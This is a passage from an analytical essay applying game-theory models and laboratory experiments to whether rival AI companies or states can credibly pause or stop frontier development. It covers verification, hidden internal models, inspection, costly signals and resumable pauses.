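A rival that never stops does more damage here, because a firm that stops alone has more to lose. Racing for ever is worth about 5.3 years of current profit and stopping alone about 3.2, so an unanswered stop loses a firm about 2 years of profit, compared with 0.44 before. A firm that overruns a common date its rival has kept loses only 0.07 years of profit, because the chance of disaster before the news arrives is less than 4 percent and the firm's profits grow while it waits. Two willing firms that were each 95 percent sure of the other would therefore both let the date pass. They would lose little if one of them then stopped first,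 since leading a willing rival is worth about 9.5 years of profit and a joint stop is worth 10.

If the hazard doubles to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the required chances fall to about 11 and 65 percent. Nobody knows the hazard to within a factor of two, so a company can't use any of these percentages to decide whether to stop. The 9 and 17 percent figures follow from the assumptions behind them and are not findings about AI firms.

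Under both sets of figures, faster news of a stop helps a firm stop first and makes a common stopping date harder to keep. But the delay at which the thresholds cross rises from 13 months to more than four years, and the chance needed at that point rises from 12 percent to about 71 percent, so a plan that suits one set of figures may be wrong for the other.

### What a rival can see

In the model, a stop produces one piece of news, which is always true. A real AI company has to use evidence that may be late, partial or false to judge whether its rival has stopped. The delay that matters therefore lasts until the company believes its rival has stopped, which may be long after it first reads the news.

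An announcement is the fastest way for a firm to show its rival that it has stopped, but it is also the weakest evidence. A firm in an assurance game has little reason to lie about stopping, because it wants to stop once its rival does. A never-stopper does have a reason to lie, because it would like to have the market to itself. Fudenberg and Koh's never-stoppers can't send false news, but a real one could issue a press release falsely saying it had stopped. If sincere and insincere firms would make the same announcement, hearing it should not change a rival's mind.

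Product releases are harder to fake, but they come late. AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI spent six months testing and revising GPT-4 before releasing it, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Among more recent models, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as ones that the companies seem to have used internally first.

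Releases can therefore mislead a rival about whether a company is still racing. After it stops training, a company may go on releasing better models for months because it had already finished them. It may also stop releasing models while working faster than ever.

The second case may become more common. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views*, 20 researchers gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep those models internal, and 20 percent expected a public release. One participant expected companies to keep their large base models to themselves, partly because competitors could learn from the models' outputs, and to sell cheaper models trained from them.

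Data centres are large enough for outsiders to find, but it is harder to tell what happens inside them. A firm that has stopped still serves its customers, and it may have moved its researchers to safety work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how AI companies use computing power and notes that customer services, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips. A busy data centre could therefore belong to a firm that has stopped or to one that is still racing. An idle one would be better evidence of a stop, but few companies would give up their revenue to provide it, and a firm could still be training somewhere else.

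### The gap between internal and released models

The best evidence on companies' internal AI models comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous abilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR found that none of these models was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by 19 May. This suggests that public documentation was at most about three months behind these companies' internal models in the spring, though a company may document a model before customers can use it.

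The gap may have widened since. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes a substantial backlog of unreleased models at OpenAI. Some were trained since 28 August and are reportedly "significantly more capable" than OpenAI's released model Astra. One scored 0.875 on the BenchCAD 2.0 benchmark, where Astra scored 0.594. Another completed 63.7 percent of the tasks in the Ironclad test, compared with Astra's 55 percent. These differences are hard to convert into months of progress.

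*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that outsiders have particular trouble assessing the most advanced unreleased models. It also argues that the public has an interest in what models do inside companies, such as research on new AI, whether or not customers can use the same models. This matters for a stop because a company that trains no new models may still use a released one to improve its algorithms.

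*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the law's boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so unclear that some working internal systems can escape the rules. Companies that agreed to stop would need a clearer boundary, since each could otherwise call its remaining work research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that hidden internal models also make it harder for firms to hold each other to a slower pace.

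### How ready inspection is

METR's pilot is the closest thing to an inspection that several leading companies have accepted, but it would be of limited use to a rival trying to learn whether another company had stopped. The pilot assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could begin operating without permission. METR let companies redact information, and any of them could have left partway through without the public being told. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities, which a rival would want to see. METR acknowledges these limits and says it designed the pilot partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies.

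The timing of assessments also matters. The first covered the four weeks to 16 March, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* puts the next between August and October. A company that stopped in April would have waited at least four months for an inspection. If that were the average delay, a firm in the running example would need about a 7 percent chance to stop first and 24 percent to stop together. In the milder race, it would need 33 percent and 96 percent. An evaluator who worked inside the company all year could greatly shorten the delay.

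Inspectors would also have to decide what to report. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) studies what happens when rivals who trade safety against speed learn each other's capabilities. Rivals compete less if they find they are far apart, but sacrifice safety to win if they find they are close. Disclosure does more harm than good when a small lead makes victory very likely, and tends to make the race safer when luck matters more. An inspector could avoid some of this danger by reporting whether a company had stopped without revealing how good its models were.

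Agreements between countries would need much more. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could prove that its AI systems lacked certain dangerous capabilities. Other countries would have to believe this of every system they knew about, and believe that there were no secret ones. To rule those out, they might have to track large amounts of computing power in the United States. Patell and Guest call the technology for checking known systems "relatively nascent". Chips with built-in limits on their use might help, but could take several more years to develop.

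Gan considers how long a working inspection system could sustain a pause. In this scenario, two countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited facilities. If one country secretly restarts its programme, the other can restart its own, provided it finds out soon enough.

Better monitoring makes this pause easier to keep, whereas faster news makes Fudenberg and Koh's joint stop harder. In Gan's model, inspectors can catch a country that cheats, and the other country can still react. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the only news a firm can get is that its rival has stopped. If that news never comes, a firm that has already stopped for good can't respond.

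Deterring cheating gets harder as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats can catch up faster. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but less than six if it began two years later. In month 19, the time needed falls below about 6.9 months, and the monitoring required to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth. If both countries also do the same additional safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts until about month 26. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

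These dates come from an illustrative scenario, but they fall well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project plan on which Gan bases the inspection scheme. They also reflect only the resources that monitoring uses, not whatever a country loses by letting inspectors see its secrets.

### Raising a rival's trust

A firm can also try to change what its rival believes about it before anyone stops. Trust is a ratio of odds, so new evidence multiplies it. If willing firms are twice as likely as never-stoppers to do something, a firm that does it doubles its rival's trust. In the running example with a two-year delay, a rival that starts with trust of 0.09 needs evidence a little over twice as likely to come from a willing firm as from a never-stopper before it will stop first. Modest gestures might be enough for that. In the milder race, a rival that starts at even odds needs evidence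 28 times as likely to come from a willing firm before it will keep a common date, and almost nothing a firm could do would provide it.

Patell and Guest describe four kinds of costly signal that might provide such evidence. Their signalling model asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That differs from a firm promising a rival that it will stop. But firms face a similar problem, because an insincere firm would also want its rival to believe it.

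Two of the signals cost the same whatever the sender does later. The sender pays a sunk cost immediately, as when a company scraps a half-finished training run. It pays an instalment cost in the future, as when a company commits itself to ten years of payments for an inspectorate. Patell and Guest argue that neither signal works for a state that expects to gain overwhelming power. An aggressive state would pay the cost, wait until it was strong enough and then attack. It would also gain more from being believed than a restrained state would.

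The payoffs in the two tables at the start suggest that firms have the same difficulty. If its rival stopped, a firm that sees the lower risk would carry on, so its promise to stop would be insincere, and it would get 20 years of current profit instead of 3.33. A firm that sees the higher risk would sincerely stop in reply, and would get at most 10 years instead of 1.18. Persuading the rival to stop is therefore worth about 16.7 years of profit to the insincere firm and at most 8.8 to the sincere one. If the two have similar profits, the insincere firm can match any sunk cost that the sincere one would pay.

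The other two signals depend on what the sender does. A state or firm ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by staking its reputation on a public promise. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation would restrain a state that no longer needed anyone's goodwill. A company remains subject to courts, customers and its own staff, so a public promise may bind it more tightly, though its investors might welcome its breaking the promise.

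A reducible cost is one the sender pays in advance and can recover by behaving well. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the state kept its commitment. They consider this one of the more promising signals, though it has little precedent.

A firm's deposit would have to exceed 10 years of current profit, because that is what the firm that sees the lower risk gains by carrying on after its rival stops. A deposit that large would reveal whether a firm was sincere, and it would make even an insincere firm prefer to stop. A sincere firm would get its money back and lose only the use of it in the meantime.

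The deposit would also have to grow. Profits rise by about 28 percent a year while both firms race, so a deposit that was just large enough today would cover only about 60 percent of what was needed in two years. A penalty that seems large now may look trivial to a much stronger actor, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Shares in the firm would hold their value better than cash, because they would rise with its profits. But even this signal, the best of the four, would need an inspector to establish whether the firm had stopped before the shares were returned.

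Trust may not last, either. Patell and Guest point out that a state's intentions can change when new people take charge, and the same is true of a company that replaces its chief executive or is sold. The company's reputation for caution may no longer apply after such a change, but a deposit still binds the new management.

If the rival is a never-stopper only because it thinks the danger is small, a firm might do better to show it evidence that the danger is large. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two AI companies that each have private evidence of risk and can choose what to disclose. If a company discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe, its rival may trust their shared evidence less. The rival knows the company wants it to slow down, so it may suspect exaggeration. A company that had always published its reassuring results along with the alarming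 ones would be easier to believe.

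## Whether a stop can be undone

A firm that stops for good can no longer make its rival regret carrying on. If it could restart, it could threaten to race again, but its rival might wait for the stop to end.

Fudenberg and Koh ruled out restarting in *Racing to Ruin*, the source of most of the results so far, and left it for future work. They studied it a month later in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

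### Choosing a speed

In the newer model, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Profits still depend on both firms' capabilities, but the danger works differently. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, disaster can strike, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap grows.

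A pause therefore offers less protection than a joint stop did in the earlier model, where the danger ended as soon as development did. Suppose the frontier is half a year's full-speed progress ahead of safety, and safety advances at half that speed, so it needs a year to catch up. If the hazard is 0.1 per year until then, the chance of disaster during the pause is nearly 10 percent. Pausing still helps, because a race would widen the gap and the danger would never end.

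Two firms that are level with safety can avoid the risk altogether by pacing, which here means both advancing at speed g. Their profits keep growing, though more slowly than in a race.

### Why a leader might wait

Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of plans. Under the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing profile, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The firm ahead may develop a little further, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, they race if they are below safety, pace if they are on it, pause if they are a little above it, and race if they are far above it.

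One of the paper's examples shows how a leader could let its rival catch up. In it, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is one half. These values are only illustrative and would be absurd as annual rates. The leader is level with safety, and its rival is 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader slows to speed g, it runs no risk, and the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time.

The leader's gain from slowing down depends on what the rival does after it draws level. If both firms then pace, slowing down is worth 0.370 per unit of the leader's current profit under the paper's formulas, compared with 0.345 for racing at once. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and slowing down is worth only 0.340, less than racing from the start.

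In this setting, a rival at full speed makes waiting more attractive to the leader, because the rival catches up quickly and both can pace sooner. The rival's speed is therefore not necessarily a threat.

### Three ranges of risk

The hazard may rise as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting level with safety worth the same as the actual race. If that race is worth R₀ per unit of current profit, then

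effective hazard = 1/R₀ − (r − α + β).

The possible equilibria depend on where this number falls:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing pacing together with racing together. Pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), which exceeds R₀ only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β). Below that cutoff, either firm could break away and secure at least R₀, whatever the other did.

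To find the upper cutoff, suppose a firm's rival will always race. A leader that slows to speed g avoids the risk until the rival reaches it, but gives up part of its lead. When the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, that brief safety is worth more than the lost lead, so the leader would slow down for a while even though its rival won't. Universal racing then can't be an equilibrium. In the example above, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9, so the same two firms might settle into either pattern.

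As g approaches zero, the cutoffs approach α − β and α, which separated deadlock, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. The middle range thus corresponds to the prisoner's dilemma, where a permanent stop could not hold, but firms that can speed up again have a way to cooperate.

The next table gives the cutoffs for annual figures closer to the running example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The hazard is assumed to be constant above the safety level, so the effective hazard equals that constant.

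| Speed of safety, g | Racing only below | Pacing only above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 9/10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

At a hazard of 0.1 a year, racing is the only equilibrium if safety advances at half speed, both racing and pacing are equilibria at three-quarters, and pacing is the only one at nine-tenths. Faster safety work makes restraint easier because it lets a firm that is holding back move almost as fast as one that isn't. But it may not rule out racing if the hazard climbs smoothly from zero instead of jumping when the frontier passes the safety level. When safety moves quickly, racing firms pull ahead of it slowly, so if the hazard climbs gently enough, racing remains an equilibrium however fast safety moves.

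Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to later dangers. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

Even in the two upper ranges, firms that have gone too far beyond safety won't pause. With g = 3/4, a hazard of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.3 (the usual 0.1 is too low, because the model requires r to exceed α − β), the formulas imply that two level firms will pause only if they are less than about ten months' progress above safety. At that distance, the pause would last about 13 months and carry a 10 percent chance of disaster. Any further out, a firm that cares only about profit would rather race for ever. So someone who thinks AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle has a strong reason to want a pause, but should also think firms less likely to pause on their own.

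The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed is the most open to doubt. A paused firm might move its capability researchers to safety work, which would raise g. But if researchers learn most about safety by studying new and more capable systems, a pause could lower g.

### The threat to race again

The firms can also sustain pacing with a grim trigger strategy, in which both pace as long as both always have, and both race forever after any departure. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when racing is a credible punishment, this works if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing at every point. The punishment is credible only if each firm wants to race against a rival that is racing, which is true if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Above the upper cutoff the threat isn't credible, but the firms don't need it there.

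A grim trigger is dangerous to rely on in practice. AI firms disagree about how far safety work has progressed, and a firm that overestimated it in good faith would appear to be cheating and set off a permanent race. The pacing profile is more forgiving because a firm that gets slightly too far ahead waits for the other, and then both pace again.

The threat of a race can also enforce agreements that aren't safe. Fudenberg and Koh construct one in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. If the firms are patient enough (r + λ below α) and the hazard is constant and in the middle range, both earn more this way than by pacing. But they also run risks that pacing would avoid, so two companies could keep such an agreement and still endanger everyone else.

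One result is more encouraging for a firm thinking of pausing alone. If firms discount the future heavily (r above α) and safety advances at more than half speed, Fudenberg and Koh can cap the chance of disaster by any given date, in every equilibrium. A firm that pauses leaves its rival in front, but the rival also wants to survive, so it has reason not to get far ahead of safety. This guarantees the paused firm a minimum payoff, which rules out the most dangerous paths.

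A firm can threaten to race only if it still can. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) makes this central to a model of two states competing for transformative AI. In the deal it studies, the state that is behind stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery with it for each new one the leader makes. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

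Paying the laggard to stop wouldn't work, although it would be simpler than sharing discoveries. The laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would eventually get so far ahead that the laggard could no longer race effectively, and the leader would then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to resume racing remains effective.

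When ordinary AI advances are very valuable, a deal also depends on the size of the initial gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a deal is possible only if the laggard starts exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one discovery behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader doesn't fear it enough to share.

A company could show others that its pause is serious by breaking up its training teams, but it would then lose its ability to resume. In a prisoner's dilemma, that would also remove the rival's reason to cooperate.

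### Racing in secret

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. To allow for hidden internal models, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model is invisible to the rival, earns nothing and endangers nobody.

A firm that is supposed to pace can then race for a time L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. With g = 3/4 and L = three months, the lead is about three weeks of full-speed progress. The rival then races too, but it can't go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap, and the firm that cheated earns more until disaster strikes.

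Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing fails at any lag when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag when it is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag, at which a secret race is worth the same as pacing.

This maximum varies widely within the middle range. With g = 3/4, a discount rate of 0.3 and a constant hazard, it is about four months at a hazard of 0.065, nearly three years at 0.08 and seven years at 0.1. A gap of three months, roughly the most that METR's findings implied for the spring of 2026, would therefore matter only to firms that barely preferred pacing.

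That is more reassuring than it should be, because internal systems are harmless in the model. If a company's internal AI could cause the disaster, a secret race would endanger everyone, including a rival that thought both were pacing. The cheating company would also face that risk sooner, which might slightly discourage cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an evaluator inside the company. Openness removes a reason to cheat, but it doesn't ensure that firms pace themselves, because a joint race remains an equilibrium however long the lag.

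### A three-month trial

The right to resume makes it easier for a firm to decide to pause on its own. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's papers works out how much easier, so the calculation below extends their earlier model to answer that question.

Firm A stops for a time T and resumes if firm B hasn't stopped by then. While A is stopped and B continues, A's expected discounted profit shrinks at the rate δ = r + λ + β.

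If B is a never-stopper, A lives on a stopped firm's income until T and then races again from a smaller base. The plan is worth

(1 − exp(−δT)) × U + exp(−δT) × R,

so compared with racing throughout, A loses (1 − exp(−δT)) × (R − U).

If B is willing, news of the pause reaches it at rate ω, and the race ends if the news arrives in time. The uncertain period now shrinks at rate δ + ω, and the plan is worth

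(1 − exp(−(δ + ω)T)) × F + exp(−(δ + ω)T) × R.

Here A gains (1 − exp(−(δ + ω)T)) × (F − R). A permanent stop had a threshold of (R − U)/(F − R), so the threshold for a trial pause is that figure multiplied by

(1 − exp(−δT)) / (1 − exp(−(δ + ω)T)).

The multiplier is always below one, because ω makes the denominator larger than the numerator.

In the running example, δ is 1.35. If news takes three months on average and the pause lasts three months, the multiplier is 0.286/0.738, or about 0.39. The required chance that B is willing falls from 6 percent to about 2.5 percent. If B never stops, A loses 0.12 years of profit, compared with 0.44 under a permanent stop. A's possible gain is 4.8 years of profit, compared with 6.5 under a permanent stop.

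In the milder race described earlier, where the hazard is 0.15, the same three-month pause lowers the required chance much more, from 32 percent to 5 percent, because a firm gives up much less by pausing for three months than by stopping permanently. A short pause achieves little when news is slow. With an average delay of two years in the running example, three months lowers the required chance only from 17 percent to 14 percent.

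A short pause can have a lower threshold than a longer stop and still be worth less. If A sees a 20 percent chance that B is willing, a three-month trial is worth 0.86 years of profit more than racing, a permanent stop 0.95 more, and an eight-month pause 1.05 more. The trial is worth the least because it often ends before B has heard of it.

The best length balances these considerations. With each week of silence B looks more like a never-stopper, and A should resume once its trust has fallen to δ/(δ + ω) times the original first-stop threshold. In the running example with a three-month average delay, this gives:

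| Chance that the rival is willing | Best length of pause |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2½ weeks |
| 5% | 3½ months |
| 10% | 5½ months |
| 20% | 8 months |
| 50% | 12 months |

If A's first pause is too short, A can't easily make up for it by pausing again. After three months without an answer, A's trust in B has fallen to 37 percent of its starting level, and a second pause has to meet the same threshold as the first.

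These results assume that restarting costs nothing. If it costs A about ten weeks' profit, the required chance in the running example rises again from 2.5 percent to just over 5 percent, which removes most of the benefit. A plan like Irving's, which keeps the capability staff employed on other work, would hold this cost down.

They also assume that A knows by the deadline whether B has stopped, and that A's pause becomes permanent if B has. If B stopped in the last week and A hadn't heard, A would resume even though B had done what A wanted. Finally, and most doubtfully, they assume that B responds to a trial pause exactly as it would to a permanent stop.

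### Following or outwaiting

A rival might reasonably not take a stop seriously if it can end in three months. Even so, in the running example, a trial stop needs no more trust than a permanent one as long as a willing rival is at least 40 percent as likely to follow the trial as a permanent stop. In the milder race, 16 percent is enough.

A rival in the assurance game would also gain nothing by waiting for the pause to run out. It already prefers to stop as soon as it hears of the pause, and if it misses the deadline, the race resumes.

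The right to resume can make a pause more persuasive to a rival that thinks the risk is lower. Suppose B puts the hazard at 0.45, as in the prisoner's dilemma at the start, and so would carry on if A stopped permanently. If A will instead resume after three months, carrying on leads back to the race and is worth only about 3.5 years of current profit to B, compared with 10 for a joint stop. B would then rather stop, provided that the joint stop lasts, so it counted as a never-stopper only because A's stop was unconditional.

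However, B will be in no hurry to stop, because its best plan is to develop until the last day of A's pause and then stop, which is worth slightly more than 10. A would lose ground for the whole three months, and everyone would bear another three months of risk. A can discourage this by not announcing when its pause will end. If B thinks that the pause could end at any moment and will last three months on average, another week of development gains B about 0.01 years of profit but carries an expected loss of about 0.5.

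Once both have stopped, a firm in B's position is still tempted to restart in secret. Over a short time h, secret work would raise the value of its future profits by a fraction (α − λ)h, after allowing for the risk of disaster. But A might notice, with probability ωh if ω now stands for the rate at which news of a restart travels, and the race would then resume, cutting B's value from J to R. Restraint holds if

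ω ≥ (α − λ) / (1 − R/J).

If B puts the hazard at 0.45, a restart could go unnoticed for an average of 13 years and the threat would still deter B. At 0.3 the limit is 20 months, and at 0.26 it is four and a half months. A firm at 0.26 barely prefers a joint stop to a joint race, so it loses little by being caught. Above α no firm is tempted, and the speed of detection doesn't matter. Hidden restarts, like hidden models, are therefore most dangerous when the firms have only a weak reason to hold back. Faster news always helps here, unlike with a permanent joint stop.

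Stafford and Trager argue that a little cheating need not ruin an agreement, and might even help by making a laggard more willing to join. Large-scale cheating would require hiring and equipment that others would probably notice. Research on algorithms is an exception, because a few people could resume it without ordering any chips.

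## Evidence from experiments and arms control on whether restraint is returned

How much a firm should trust its rival depends on how often restraint is returned in practice, which can only be learned from evidence. Economists have measured this in laboratory experiments with small sums of money. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each sometimes held back on weapons in the hope that the other would do the same.

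### Moving in turn

The usual laboratory game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. In *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007) had 132 students in Antwerp play it once. Each player got 6 euros if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 8 and the cooperator got nothing.

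A second player who sees cooperation therefore earns 2 euros more by defecting. If second players always answer defection with defection, a first player who cooperates loses 2 euros when the cooperation isn't returned and gains 4 when it is, so cooperating first pays if more than one in three second players would return it. This is the same calculation as the first-stop threshold, with euros in place of future profits. The students also guessed how often others would return cooperation, and their guesses were about right on average. That is mildly encouraging for a firm that has to judge its rival, although the students were judging people very like themselves.

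Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied the payoffs and ran the game in both Britain and the United States. Subjects played ten games, each with a new partner, and learned the result after each one. Whether second players cooperated depended mainly on what the first player had done, which suggests that they were repaying cooperation rather than simply being generous. But people cooperated less as the games went on. When Clark and Sefton doubled the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, second players returned cooperation less often. In that version, mutual cooperation no longer earned the largest combined sum. The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma table at the start, where the firms together get 20 if both stop and 21.25 if only one does.

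Few people return cooperation regardless of how much they could gain by defecting. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022), 138 Americans played eight versions of the game and saw no results until the end. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 500 points, and defecting against a cooperator earned 600 or 800. Only 13 percent returned cooperation in all eight versions, and another 13 percent defected throughout. The rest changed their plans at least once. They were less likely to return cooperation when defecting earned them 60 percent more than cooperating, rather than 20 percent more, and more likely to return it when defecting would hurt the first player more. A firm in the prisoner's dilemma table gains 100 percent by carrying on after its rival stops, which is a larger gain than any in the experiment.

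### In turn or at once

People can cooperate more when they move in turn than when they move at the same time. *Prisoners and their dilemma* (Khadjavi and Lange, 2013) compared students with women in a German prison. According to ZME Science, 37 percent of the students cooperated when both players chose at the same time, and 63 percent when they moved in turn. The share of student pairs in which both cooperated rose from 13 to 39 percent, which implies that about three in five second players returned cooperation. Among the prisoners, 56 percent cooperated when both players chose at the same time, but going first did not make them more cooperative.

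Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, made a fuller comparison, with 540 people in Valencia. In some groups, partners chose at the same time. In others, one chose first and the other saw that choice before choosing. Each person played 50 games, with the same partner throughout each game. After every round, the game continued with a probability of one half or three quarters, depending on the version. In each round, mutual defection paid 25 points, defecting alone paid 50 and cooperating alone paid 12. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version.

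Because partners met again, even a selfish player could benefit from cooperating. In five of the six versions, a player who expected their partner to cooperate until betrayed did best to do the same, so the game as a whole was an assurance game. Ghidoni and Suetens calculated how likely a partner had to be to cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile when both players chose at once. This minimum probability, which corresponds to the joint-stop threshold, ranged from 16 to 81 percent across the five versions. A player who moves second doesn't need that confidence, because they have already seen what their partner did.

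Once people had practised, moving in turn raised cooperation in the opening round by 38 to 41 percentage points in the three versions that required the most trust. In the version that required the least, nearly everyone cooperated either way, and in the next easiest the difference was too small to be sure of. In the sixth version, where cooperation couldn't be worthwhile, nearly everyone defected either way. These results fit the case for stopping first quite well, because they show that letting one player see the other's move makes a large difference when joint action would be worthwhile but takes a lot of trust.

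Second players returned cooperation between 44 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the version of the game, and rarely cooperated after the first player defected. In the three versions where defecting cost second players the most, a handful of people made most of the defections. These people are the closest laboratory equivalent to never-stoppers, because they refused to cooperate even when cooperating would have earned them more.

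Some people were also willing to follow but reluctant to lead. In the version where cooperation couldn't pay, 18 of the 54 people who met a cooperative first player returned cooperation more than half the time. When they went first, 14 of those 18 cooperated less often than would have paid them, given how others in their group behaved. A firm's reluctance to stop first may therefore be weak evidence that it wouldn't stop after a rival did.

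The second players in these games saw the first move immediately, before it could do any harm, as though the detection speed were infinite. Quick replies also help when nobody has a fixed turn. In a 60-second game in which players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 90 percent or more in most versions, more than double the rate in games divided into eight turns. But those players could withdraw cooperation as quickly as they offered it, so the result is stronger evidence for a pause that a firm can end than for a permanent stop.

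### Leaders and larger groups

In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a fund that benefits everyone. A leader who gives first sometimes encourages others to give. Ghidoni and Suetens cite a 2005 experiment by Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund in which people contributed more when a leader with private information about the game moved first. When everyone has the same information, the results are mixed. This supports the earlier suggestion that a firm's stop may persuade its rival by revealing something about the danger, not only by setting an example.

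Going first can also reduce total contributions. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, found that in one version of a public goods game, two people gave less in total when they moved in turn, as theory had predicted. When one person's money can replace another's, the first player can give little and leave the second to make up the shortfall, while a generous first player makes the second's money less necessary. Likewise, if each AI firm added separately to the danger, one firm's stopping might make its rival feel less need to stop.

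A 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil comes closer to several firms stopping together. Players simultaneously chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each earned more when the lowest effort in the group was higher, but paid for their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30 a round, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Nobody could gain by choosing less than 7 if all the others chose 7. Most pairs who stayed together settled on the highest effort, but groups of 14 to 16 people fell to the lowest within ten rounds, because in a large group it was enough to fear that one person would choose a low effort.

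### Why generous second players don't settle the matter

Second players who return cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma give up money, which shows that many people care about fairness or repaying kindness. A firm's decision to follow a rival's restraint may not depend on either motive, because in an assurance game following is in its own interest. The rate at which students in Antwerp gave up 2 euros is therefore weak evidence of how many firms see themselves as being in an assurance game.

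If the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, generosity would matter, but it would be much harder to sustain than in the experiments. Managers who followed a rival's stop would have to explain to investors, who might replace them, why they had given up so much of the firm's potential value. Clark and Sefton, and also Gächter and colleagues, found that people were less willing to return cooperation as it became more expensive, even though the sums were small and the money was their own.

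Most of the cooperation in repeated games also seems to be strategic. When second players could make a separate choice for the last round, many who had cooperated earlier planned to defect once cooperating could no longer benefit them. A permanent stop resembles a last round because neither leaves any threat of punishment. So the high rates of returned cooperation in repeated games are better evidence about pauses than about permanent stops.

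### Two experiments on an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned 2.4 points per round against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or each won 50 if they were level.

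A company that won or tied could then lose everything it had earned in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

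The rules make mutual restraint hard to sustain. Two companies that always play safe can expect 59 points each. If both always play unsafe, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent. They therefore gain nothing by both holding back at the lowest risk. At the higher risks both do better by holding back, but either can win the whole prize by playing unsafe in a single round against a rival that always plays safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a company that does this has a 10 percent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points.

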